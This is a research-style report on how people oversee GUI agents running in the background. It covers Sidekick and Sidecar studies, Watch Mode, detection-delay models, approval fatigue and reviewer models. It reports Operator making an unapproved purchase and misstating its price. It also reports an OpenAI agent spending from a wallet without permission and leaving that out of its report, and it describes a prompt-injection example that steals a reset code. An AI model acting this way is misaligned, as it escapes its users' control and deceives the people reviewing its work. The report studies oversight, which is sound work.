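| Chat only | 148 | 79 | 2.51 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Text display | 139 | 69 | 2.32 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Sidekick | 162 | 98 | 1.31 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

People scored 29% higher with the agent and a plain chat window than by hand, and 41% higher with Sidekick. They scored 20% higher with the text display, but that gain could plausibly be chance (p = .075, above the usual threshold of .05). Sidekick clearly beat the text display, but its 14-point lead over chat in total score was only marginally significant (p = .079). On the spreadsheet alone, Sidekick led chat by nearly 20 points, a clear difference (p = .006).

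Sidekick's lead is smaller in the total score than on the spreadsheet because people using it scored slightly lower on the sums. Subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about 64 points for Sidekick, 69 for chat and 70 for the text display. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but at least one participant found Sidekick distracting: "Too many things going on split my attention and threw me off."

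Most of the spreadsheet lead came from catching the agent's mistakes. People with Sidekick left 1.2 fewer wrong grades than people with chat, a difference of 18 points at 15 points each. The size of the lead depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty for a wrong grade had been 3 points instead of 12 and everyone had behaved the same way, Sidekick's lead over chat in total score would have been less than 4 points. A better display matters much more when one wrong entry could fail a student than when mistakes have minor consequences.

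The agent also made the work feel easier. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, people rated doing both jobs by hand at 64 and working with the agent at 53 to 56, with no significant difference between the three displays. But they still had to give the agent a lot of attention, and one participant said that monitoring "becomes an extra task". If each switch was one visit, people spent nearly three of the eight minutes with the agent when they had only chat and a little under two when they had Sidekick, though neither the number of switches nor the time per switch differed significantly.

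The experiment shows that handing the spreadsheet to an agent and checking on it beats doing everything by hand, at least when the agent makes two mistakes in every 16 entries. The experiment had no session in which people did only the sums, so it doesn't show how much the agent distracted them from their main job. It also had no session in which people had to watch the agent throughout.

### How an unchanging display can mislead

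The text display gave people more information than chat alone, yet on average they did slightly worse with it. The points and the number of wrong grades imply that people finished with about 36 correct grades with chat, 38 with Sidekick and 32 with the text display. Chat and the text display led to similar numbers of wrong grades, so the text display's shortfall must have been grades left blank. The agent had probably stalled or fallen behind without the user noticing.

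When a small window at the edge of their vision doesn't change, people tend to assume that all is well. The text display stayed the same colour whether the agent was working or stuck, and one participant said it "made it seem everything was fine". The summary did change, but people had to stop doing their sums to read it, and another participant found it impossible to do both at once. With chat alone, nothing on the screen suggested that things were going well, so people had to go and look.

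Sidekick's colours could also give false reassurance. A second AI model compares screenshots from before and after each step and classifies the step as a success or failure. The window turns yellow after more than three failures in a row. After more than eight, it turns red and Sidekick pauses the agent. Two wrong grades in an otherwise good column would not turn the window yellow, so it could easily have stayed green through the mistakes that lost participants the most points.

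Even so, people with Sidekick caught more of those mistakes. Twenty-one of the 30 said the colours made the agent's state clear, which would have helped when it got stuck. The replay, the thumbnail and the highlighting of recently changed cells probably helped more with isolated wrong grades. One participant usually checked the cell the agent had just finished. Chang and colleagues tested all these features together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A designer who copied only the coloured window might get much less of the benefit.

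### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Participants in that experiment always had more sums to do. At work, people have to decide how to use a wait, and a short one can be hard to use. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use AI agents every day, mostly for tasks such as coding, research, and making images and video. These agents also made people wait, for anything from 15 seconds to several minutes, though they were not GUI agents.

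Ten of the 12 interviewees often watched the agent in case it made a mistake. Sometimes this helped: one saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. More often they couldn't follow its reasoning and felt they were wasting time. Eleven also switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media. They found it easy to stay away longer than they meant to, particularly on Twitter. Nobody could tell how long a wait would last. One interviewee said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", and described missing the end of runs all the time, even when watching for it.

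Miller (1968), *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, helps explain the difficulty. Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, argued that people lose their train of thought if a computer takes more than about two seconds to answer in the middle of a problem. They will wait longer once they have finished a step and no longer have to hold it in mind. If a delay will exceed 15 seconds, he wrote, the system should let the user do something else and collect the answer when convenient, which is a fair description of background execution, 57 years before Operator. He called his figures "the best calculated guesses", but the principle fits what the interviewees said.

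He also suggested that efficiency drops suddenly at certain points as delays grow. Once a person's attention has shifted, a ten-second answer may be no better than one that takes five minutes. If he was right, making an agent somewhat faster won't help its user much unless it becomes fast enough to hold their attention.

As GUI agents have become faster, the wait for them may have become harder to use for other work. A user can work properly on something else during a 50-minute lamp search, but the minute and a half that GPT-6 Astra averaged in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests is barely enough to open and answer an email.

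Participants in the study by Pu and colleagues repeatedly asked to be told how much longer they would have to wait. The researchers tried using an AI model to predict the length of each wait, but its estimates were not accurate enough and tended to be too long. Even an accurate countdown might not help much. In *Counting the Wait*, Tan and Nov (2026) made 425 people wait 10, 30 or 60 seconds halfway through a set of visual puzzles. Waits felt longer with no timer than with a countdown, but the countdown was more frustrating than a timer that counted up. None of the displays significantly affected how well people did on the remaining puzzles. However, these people had no other task to switch to while they waited, and an estimate would be more useful to someone deciding whether to start another job.

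### Sidecar keeps the user on the task

Based on the interviews, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat assistant beside the agent's chat in the same browser tab. It reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and output so far. Below the chat, it lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified and ideas the user might want to explore. In the researchers' example, where an agent is building a web page for organising a shared dinner, Sidecar points out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes and suggests keeping track of allergies. The user can discuss these points with Sidecar, then draft the next instruction for the agent. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work, and participants liked being able to try out half-formed ideas without the agent acting on them.

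Sixteen people at a large technology company tested Sidecar. Each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos, and half built small web tools. The typical wait for the agent was a little over a minute. Without Sidecar, people spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, and they left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time in other tabs and left in 7 of 63 waits. These figures miss some distractions. For example, one participant without Sidecar kept the agent on the screen but picked up a phone.

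| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted from the task | 6 | 3 |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

These five differences, out of 11 questions, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The last is a drawback. Some of the extra thinking was about the task itself, which participants welcomed, but they also had to interpret Sidecar's suggestions and work out how they related to what the agent was doing. One participant was comfortable thinking a single step ahead, but another suggestion would appear while they were following up the first, and then it felt like a loop of "thinking ahead on the step that you're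 thinking ahead on".

Participants did not report understanding what the agent was doing significantly better, or noticing significantly more choices that they hadn't asked for. The second result is a little surprising, since Sidecar lists those choices. In the interviews afterwards, however, six people said Sidecar had helped them discover an unwanted decision before the run ended. One used it to interrupt the agent early, which also avoids finishing a run that the user will throw away.

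The researchers did not grade the videos or web tools, so the study shows only that people felt they had made more progress. They rated their own success about the same with both versions. All 16 participants knew which version they were using, and five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

Sidecar keeps the user on the task for nearly the whole run, so it doesn't reduce attended time the way background execution does, but it gives them something useful to do. That suits someone designing a web page, who will have more instructions to give when the agent stops. It would do little for someone whose agent is booking a campsite, because there is not much to plan once the dates are settled. They would probably rather get on with their own work, or they may just want a rest. One of the 12 people in the first round of interviews said that "not every window of time needs to be filled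 with a system".

### The cost of coming back

Answering an agent's question may take only a few seconds, but getting back to other work takes longer. In a Cardiff University experiment described in Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009), people were slower to take the next step of a simple computer task after an interruption of only five seconds. *Souffleur* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a goal fades from memory while a person attends to something else, and the person has to recall it before continuing. On-screen reminders and a warning before the interruption both make this quicker.

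Delays in real offices can be much longer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded how 27 people at Microsoft used their computers over two weeks. When people switched to an email alert immediately, they spent an average of nearly 10 minutes on the email and whatever else caught their attention, then took an average of more than 16 minutes to settle back into the suspended work. A few very long absences raised these averages. The time wasn't all wasted, because people often dealt with other messages while they were away, but they spent longer on such diversions than they realised.

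The fan-out estimate in the previous section allowed one extra minute for each switch between errands. That may be about right for someone who only manages agents, but it could be far too low for someone writing a report. In the campsite example, a successful run saved the user 7 minutes of attention, and one question from the agent could take more than that if it led the user to check email as well.

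Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned to a window sooner when at least three-quarters of it had stayed visible than when other windows had almost covered it. They proposed showing thumbnails of suspended work and replaying the user's last few actions. Sidekick does both for the agent's work, but users need the same help returning to their own work after dealing with the agent.

Interruptions don't always reduce the amount of work people finish. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails as a human resources manager while a supposed supervisor interrupted them about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes when nobody interrupted them. They made no more errors, though their emails were slightly shorter. But they reported more stress, frustration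 and effort after only 20 minutes. An agent that keeps asking questions could therefore leave its user's output unchanged but make the work more stressful and frustrating. The lower workload in the experiment by Chang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because they compared minding an agent with doing two jobs by hand, not with doing one job without interruption.

### Why watching can feel worthwhile

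People's opinions of these displays need some caution, because seeing work in progress can make a wait more appealing even if it achieves nothing. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that showed it was working on their request to one that gave identical results instantly. This may partly explain why Android Authority's reviewer thought that watching ChatGPT agent was the best thing about it.

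It could also have raised Sidekick's ratings. Participants found Sidekick more helpful than the other two displays, and one said that the animation of the agent's actions made the answers seem more "real". But an agent looks just as busy when it copies the wrong grade. The drop in wrong grades, from 2.51 to 1.31, is therefore much better evidence for Sidekick than its ratings, and Sidecar has no comparable result.

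### From eight minutes to an hour

Participants in the Sidekick experiment were 22.6 years old on average, and most reported a technical major or profession. They may be quicker than most people to learn an unfamiliar display and to notice when an agent is having trouble. Because each participant tried every display, the makeup of the sample affects comparisons between displays less than it affects estimates of how much time other users would save.

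The choice of main task probably matters more. People scored a point on the sums about every five seconds, not counting the time they spent with the agent, and they had nothing to remember after each sum. Miller thought people could best tolerate a delay at this kind of stopping point. A person halfway through a paragraph or a legal argument has much more to recall after looking at the agent, so the experiment probably underestimates how much each visit disrupts that kind of work.

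Checking was also unusually easy because the right answers were in a reference table. Participants saw their score after every session, so they soon had reason to expect mistakes. Many real errands have no such table, and an agent that is right 99 times out of 100 would give people much less reason to keep checking. The experiment can't show whether Sidekick's users would have caught its one mistake.

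People can't check on the agent this often during a long run. Participants switched tasks about 12 times in eight minutes, or once every 40 seconds. At that rate, an hour-long run would involve about 90 switches and take up 13 to 21 minutes with the agent. Most people would surely check less often, so each check would have to cover more of the agent's work. Sidekick replays the steps since the last visit while the agent waits, which is tolerable when the user has been away for 40 seconds but would be tedious after 40 minutes. Chang and colleagues suggest summaries that start with the most important results and let the user look into the rest, but haven't tested them.

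In other ways, an hour is easier to use than eight minutes. The user can go to a meeting or write several pages, and if the agent needs nothing until it finishes, the user is interrupted only once. Background execution may therefore save more attention on a long run than these experiments suggest, if the agent rarely stops to ask for help. But a mistake in the fifth minute can affect everything the agent does in the next 55.

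Both experiments also gave each person only one main agent to follow. Four of the people who tested Sidecar said they sometimes run several agents at once, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep up. A coloured window for each of five agents would take up much of a laptop screen, and a single window for all five would have to show which one needs attention. Chang and colleagues have proposed such a combined display but have not built it.

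## What is lost when nobody watches the agent live?

A user who watches an agent work can stop it before it makes a mistake. Background execution replaces most of this **real-time oversight** with **after-the-fact review**, checking the result or the record of a run once it has ended. The user can still find mistakes this way, but may be unable to undo them. How much protection is lost depends on the task and on how well people watch, since they often don't watch very well.

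### Eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. He says he signed the agent in to his grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid another $18.24 in fees and tip.

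OpenAI designed Operator to ask for approval before any purchase, and admitted to Fowler that this safeguard had failed. If he had stayed to watch, he would probably have seen Operator open the checkout page, which he hadn't asked it to do, and could have stopped it. Operator's report afterwards would not have told him the right price, because it gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" among the agent's risks. A refund may make up for a mistaken grocery order, but nobody can recall an email that a client has read. Even a good record of the run can't undo such a mistake. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, argues that Google can trace a shopping agent's spending, but the trace doesn't help once the agent has bought something the user didn't approve.

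Watching also lets a user catch a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it. Fowler had Operator look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he checked its browser window and saw that the price was "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. Operator had missed the minus sign. Fowler caught the mistake before it did any harm, but if he had told Operator to switch him to any plan under $20 and gone out, it might have signed him up for a new contract at $55.

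A watching user may also notice that someone is manipulating the agent. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant that fits a group's calendars and emails. While researching, the agent reads a comment in which an attacker tells it to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another website. A user watching live would see the agent leave the restaurant pages to search for the code, but one who came back later would find a restaurant recommendation and have to read the record of the whole run to learn what else had happened.

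OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often the model resisted such attacks in a set of difficult cases. Using its visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. It resisted only 78% of attempts to extract private information already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first. The last model used in Operator resisted slightly more of both, at 80% and 75%. These tests excluded OpenAI's other protections, which included requiring the user to watch.

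### Watch Mode

On sensitive sites, such as email and financial ones, Operator worked only while the user supervised its browser window, a restriction OpenAI called Watch Mode. Instacart apparently didn't count as sensitive, since Operator kept working there after Fowler had left.

In ChatGPT agent, Watch Mode turned on when the agent used its browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI listed this rule as a protection against prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes, and users who request harmful tasks. It presumably hinders those users because they can't run tasks in bulk if they have to watch each one.

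Watch Mode conflicts with background execution more directly than any other rule. A cloud desktop frees the user's screen, but that helps little if the agent stops when the user turns to something else. Suppose the agent takes 30 minutes to book a campsite, and in the second minute it opens the user's email in its browser to check which weekend a friend suggested. The user would then have to keep watching for the other 28 minutes, even though the campsite's website isn't sensitive. If the agent opened the email only at the end, to tell the friend about the booking, the user would have to watch for only a minute or two. A user who knew this could avoid nearly half an hour of watching by looking up the weekend themselves and including it in the request.

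OpenAI used the same rule in Atlas, its ChatGPT web browser, released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent pauses on sites such as financial institutions to make sure the user is watching. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the user had to keep the tab active. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) reports trying this on an online bank and on GitHub. Neither seemed to trigger this Watch Mode, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application. He tested only two sites, in launch week, so he may have hit an early bug or chosen sites that OpenAI hadn't classed as sensitive.

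Willison compared the idea to a driver-assisted car that makes the driver keep hands on the wheel. He thought it reasonable in theory but wanted to see it working before he counted it as protection. The comparison also suggests a weakness that fixing bugs would not remove, since a tab can be active while the user reads a phone, just as a driver can keep hands on the wheel without watching the road. Users also had good reason to look elsewhere. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI was asking people to monitor an agent that took 10 minutes to put three items in an Amazon cart and 16 minutes to find flights.

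In July 2026, OpenAI took a different approach with a remote browser for ChatGPT Work, the product that replaced ChatGPT agent. According to the first version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a run could continue after the user left, but only on public pages. The agent could not sign in to a website, so nobody had to watch it use an account. It also could not pay for anything, and the task stopped if a site required a sign-in or payment.

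That restriction lasted only weeks. OpenAI began letting the cloud browser sign in to sites on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer welcomed the change, having spent too much time each week clicking around sites that need a login to check statistics and sponsors' bookings. By November, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said the agent could keep working on signed-in sites after users had closed their computer or turned off their phone. The agent pauses when it needs information or a login, and before an action that would be hard to reverse or would commit the user to something, such as a payment. Once the user has logged in, later tasks can use the same login until it expires.

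OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser don't mention Watch Mode. The company had earlier launched an agent that stopped if nobody supervised it in an email account. Nineteen months later, it was offering one that could reconcile invoices and update accounting records with the user's computer off. OpenAI no longer required the user to be present and instead set rules about what the agent may do alone. These rules work well for payments, because a payment is a single step at which the agent can stop. They work less well when the harm comes from reading, as when an agent finds a reset code in a mailbox, or from many small edits that each seem too minor to ask the user about.

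The older rule lasted longer in Atlas. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still said the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites to ensure the user was watching. People who want to watch can also use the browser described in OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, where they and ChatGPT see the same page. For many tasks on signed-in sites, OpenAI therefore lets users decide whether to watch, as does Google, which only advises people to supervise Gemini Agent closely.

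### How long an error stands

Most users of a background agent check on it from time to time while it runs, so an error may go unnoticed for a while. The **detection delay** is the time between the agent's error and a person noticing it.

Suppose an agent acts six times a minute and the user checks it every 5 minutes. An error is equally likely to occur at any time between checks, so it goes unnoticed for an average of 2.5 minutes, during which the agent takes 15 more actions. If the user has four agents and checks them in turn, one every 5 minutes, each agent is checked every 20 minutes, and an error goes unnoticed for an average of 10 minutes, or 60 actions.

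This assumes that a look always reveals the error. If it does so only with probability *q*, and *T* is the time between looks at the same agent, the average delay is

*T* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

| Average detection delay | One agent | Four agents checked in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Every look reveals the error | 2.5 minutes, 15 actions | 10 minutes, 60 actions |
| Half of all looks reveal it | 7.5 minutes, 45 actions | 30 minutes, 180 actions |

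Even the second row may be optimistic, because it treats each look as a fresh chance to catch the error. A user who overlooks the wrong weekend on a booking form may miss it just as easily next time. Some errors also disappear from view. Once the agent has moved on to the payment page, the user may see a card form and a total, but no dates.

A short run may end before the user first checks on it. GPT-6 Astra's desktop tasks took a minute and a half on average, so a user who checks every 5 minutes will usually find the run already finished. With runs this short, people either watch the whole time or rely on reviewing the run afterward.

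Faster agents also make occasional checks less useful on long runs. An agent that acts 24 times a minute instead of six takes 60 actions rather than 15 in the same 2.5 minutes. Speed also gives a person watching continuously less time to react, so the slowness that people complained about in Operator made it easier to supervise. Ten seconds between actions is enough to read a page and press stop, but an agent that sends several actions in one batch may finish them before the user has understood the first.

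Checking more often shortens the delay but takes more attention. In the campsite example, five 30-second checks during the run would raise the user's attended time from 3 minutes to 5.5. The agent would then need to succeed 55% of the time, rather than 30%, to save the user attention. These figures don't include the time it takes to get back to other work.

A simple model shows how often it is worth looking. Let each look take *k* minutes, let the agent make an error once in every *M* minutes on average, and let each minute that an error stands add *r* minutes of repair. Looking every *T* minutes then costs *k*/*T* + *rT*/(2*M*) minutes of attention per minute of running, which is lowest when

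*T* = √(2*kM*/*r*)

Suppose each look takes the user half a minute, the agent makes one error an hour, and each minute an error goes unnoticed adds a minute of repair. The user should then look about every 8 minutes. If the agent improves to one error every four hours, the best interval doubles to about 15 minutes, and the average error goes unnoticed about twice as long. The user is still better off because there are only a quarter as many errors, but each remaining error takes about twice as long to repair on average.

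In the model, damage builds up steadily. That is roughly true when the agent fills in a spreadsheet using the wrong exchange rate, but a mistaken purchase or email does all its damage at once, so occasional checks can prevent it only by chance.

### How well people watch

A user who never looks away has almost no detection delay, provided that they notice what is on the screen. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. She doubted that operators could do this. She cited research showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't watch it effectively for more than about half an hour, which is how long the campsite agent runs.

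Bainbridge also worried that operators who only monitor a process lose the skills and up-to-date knowledge they need to take over. Users are unlikely to forget how to book a campsite, but someone who has half-watched an agent for 20 minutes and then has to step in may not know which sites it has ruled out or why.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system checked for faults and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability, whether high or low, were much worse at noticing missed faults than people whose system's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed missed faults efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. The poor monitoring seems to have come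 mostly from having other work to do, and the purpose of background execution is to let the user do other work.

Among studies of GUI agents, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) tested most directly whether people watching an agent protect themselves from manipulation. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers tested 16 of these, each built into its own imitation of a shop, social network or video site. They first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

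The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, so about 11 people did each task alone and about 11 supervised it. Supervising meant watching a recording of Operator, with its written plan in one panel and its browser in another. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

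| Share of people who avoided the dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| An extra item that the site slips into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| A harmful setting chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40% | 25% |

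In Tang and colleagues' figures, people fell for the dark pattern less often with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks and more often in two. In the other four, they avoided it every time with or without supervision. Tang and colleagues say that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 tasks, which is four more than their figures show.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. On the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided by itself, they succeeded 91% to 100% of the time, but mostly they only had to let the agent carry on. The last five patterns in the table, where Operator had stopped to ask, are a better test of human judgement. On average, people avoided these 33% of the time alone and 54% of the time as supervisors, so supervisors still fell for nearly half of them.

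Some of the improvement came from people stopping the agent before it had finished the task. They often did this because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping it avoided the manipulation, often without their having noticed it.

Supervisors paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and several admitted looking only at the item the agent selected. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site later and realised they might be too small. A person watching an agent shop may therefore notice a strange click but miss a better product two rows down.

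The display added to the difficulty. Eight people kept switching between the plan and the browser and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, which took attention away from the website.

The participants had no other work to do, and the recordings spared them the live agent's long waits. They would probably have noticed less after 40 minutes with a live agent. However, they could only accept or reject what they saw, whereas a real user can correct the agent and let it continue. They also had no money at stake, since every purchase used a fictional identity.

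So live watching was never a very reliable safeguard, and a user who stops watching loses less than it might seem. But how much they lose depends on what replaces it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, even partial attention helped a lot when it went to the right place. People spent most of their time doing sums, but a better display still roughly halved the number of wrong grades they left uncorrected.

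### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. Most of its evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval for all of them. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

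Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each step to letting it work and intervening when something goes wrong. It argues that people need to be in a position to intervene, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action, because that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

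Someone who clicks "approve" 50 times in an hour is unlikely to read all 50 requests, whereas a person who interrupts the agent has at least noticed something. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

But the figures count interruptions, not the errors people missed. A beginner who refuses a bad action when Claude asks for approval may not need to interrupt it, so the 5% probably understates how often beginners step in. Experienced people may also be giving Claude harder work, which would need more correction. And an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. People supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

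Whether this is weaker oversight or a different kind depends on where the user is. Half of Claude's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, so most of these users are very unlikely to have left. A programmer who turns on automatic approval and watches the screen has switched to another kind of oversight, but one who goes to a meeting can neither approve actions nor interrupt them. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these cases, and background execution encourages users to leave. Leaving is most tempting during the longest runs, which have also become longer. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though the figure has since fallen somewhat.

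Programming is also unusually easy to supervise this way, as Anthropic acknowledges. People can run a program to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and go back if necessary before anyone else uses it. Errands on the web can seldom be checked and undone before they affect other people.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built with Claude, about half of them in software engineering. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, about a third of 50-action runs would include at least one. The share is probably higher for GUI agents running errands, because many errands end in a payment or a message. Claude also detected some human involvement less often in actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), and Anthropic regards both figures as upper limits. One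 likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

### Few recorded incidents

Few documented cases clearly involve a GUI agent and an absent user, though one might expect many by now if unwatched agents often did serious damage. The best example is still Fowler's egg purchase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records the purchase as an unauthorised transaction that got past OpenAI's safeguard. The AI Agent Index, a 2025 survey of AI agents, lists no known incidents in its entry *ChatGPT Agent*.

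On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked a different kind of agent, an internal research model, to update a cryptocurrency trading app and test it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get the free tokens it needed, so it used a wallet that already held some, without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. But *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the model left the spending out of its report. Anyone who reviewed the work by reading that report would have missed the spending, much as anyone who relied on Operator's report would have got the price of the eggs wrong. A later check has to use something other than the agent's own report, such as a bank statement or a recording of the screen.

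The short list doesn't show that mistakes are rare. OpenAI's tests of Operator found errors on 13% of standard tasks when it didn't ask for confirmation. Most such errors are too small to report, and people who lose $20 to a wrong order are more likely to ask the shop for a refund than to report it to a database. Fowler was a journalist testing a new product, so he had a reason to investigate and a place to publish.

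He also found out within minutes because his card company alerted him. An error that doesn't involve a payment may not trigger a similar alert. During the same week of tests, Operator got a date wrong on a calendar, and an absent user might discover that kind of mistake only by missing the appointment.

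## What can take the place of continuous watching?

Fowler learned of the egg purchase from a card alert, after the money was spent. A user who isn't watching needs to learn of errors sooner or limit the damage they can do. Developers mostly rely on four safeguards: the agent asks for approval before certain actions, a second AI model checks what it does, the user reviews the finished work, and the user sets limits before the run starts. Most of the evidence on how well these work comes from programming, and only some of it applies to errands on the web.

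### Asking before acting

A **confirmation** is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve a specific action, such as a purchase, before completing it. The agent may have picked the wrong date 15 minutes earlier, but until the user approves the action, the mistake has only wasted time.

In OpenAI's tests from July 2025, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many requests as missing. For critical actions, the rate was 100% for payments and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for important messages. Still, tests are easier than the open web. Operator's models scored about the same on the general measure (90.8% and 92.1%), yet Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking.

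These figures measure only how often the agent asks, not how often the user gives the right answer. If a request includes the price of a flight but not the date, the user can easily approve the wrong flight. Some errors never lead to a request, since an agent that has overlooked the cheapest flight, for example, has no reason to ask about it.

### Requests that nobody answers

Users can leave the computer while Operator works, but the run waits for them when it needs approval or reaches a login page. When Operator came out, Futurism complained that the approval requests meant users couldn't just walk away. A price can also change during the wait. Suppose an agent finds a $310 flight at 2:10 and asks whether to buy it, but the user is in a meeting until 3:00. By then the fare may be $340. The agent has to check the price again and, if it has risen, ask again, and it may have to wait again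 if the user is busy.

An agent can sometimes do other work while it waits, as in the model by Wang and colleagues, but an agent that has finished comparing flights and only has to buy one has no other work to do. Waiting is a bigger problem in jobs with many requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe this problem at OpenAI, where Codex had to wait for approval of routine steps such as opening a network connection. They write that such restrictions "often make long-running background sessions impossible".

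### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because someone who reads every request carefully will also approve 97% if 97% of the commands are safe.

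An experiment in the August report is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files, but that wouldn't explain why testers refused so much less often later in the session.

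Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole job, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the gap must be taste, since people have opinions about how to do a job and few about a single command. But the gap also suggests that users think more about one request covering everything that matters than about ten small ones.

People also turn off permission requests that annoy them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A safeguard that interrupts too often can therefore protect the user less than one that rarely interrupts.

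A web errand usually needs one or two approvals, not 50, so the habit should take longer to form. But someone who hands over several errands a day will see hundreds of similar requests in a few months, nearly all of them fine.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by having another AI model decide most approvals. When the agent proposes an action that could do harm, the software holds it while this reviewer model compares it with the user's instructions and a set of rules. The action goes ahead if the reviewer approves it. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, and the user hears about it only if the agent can't find one.

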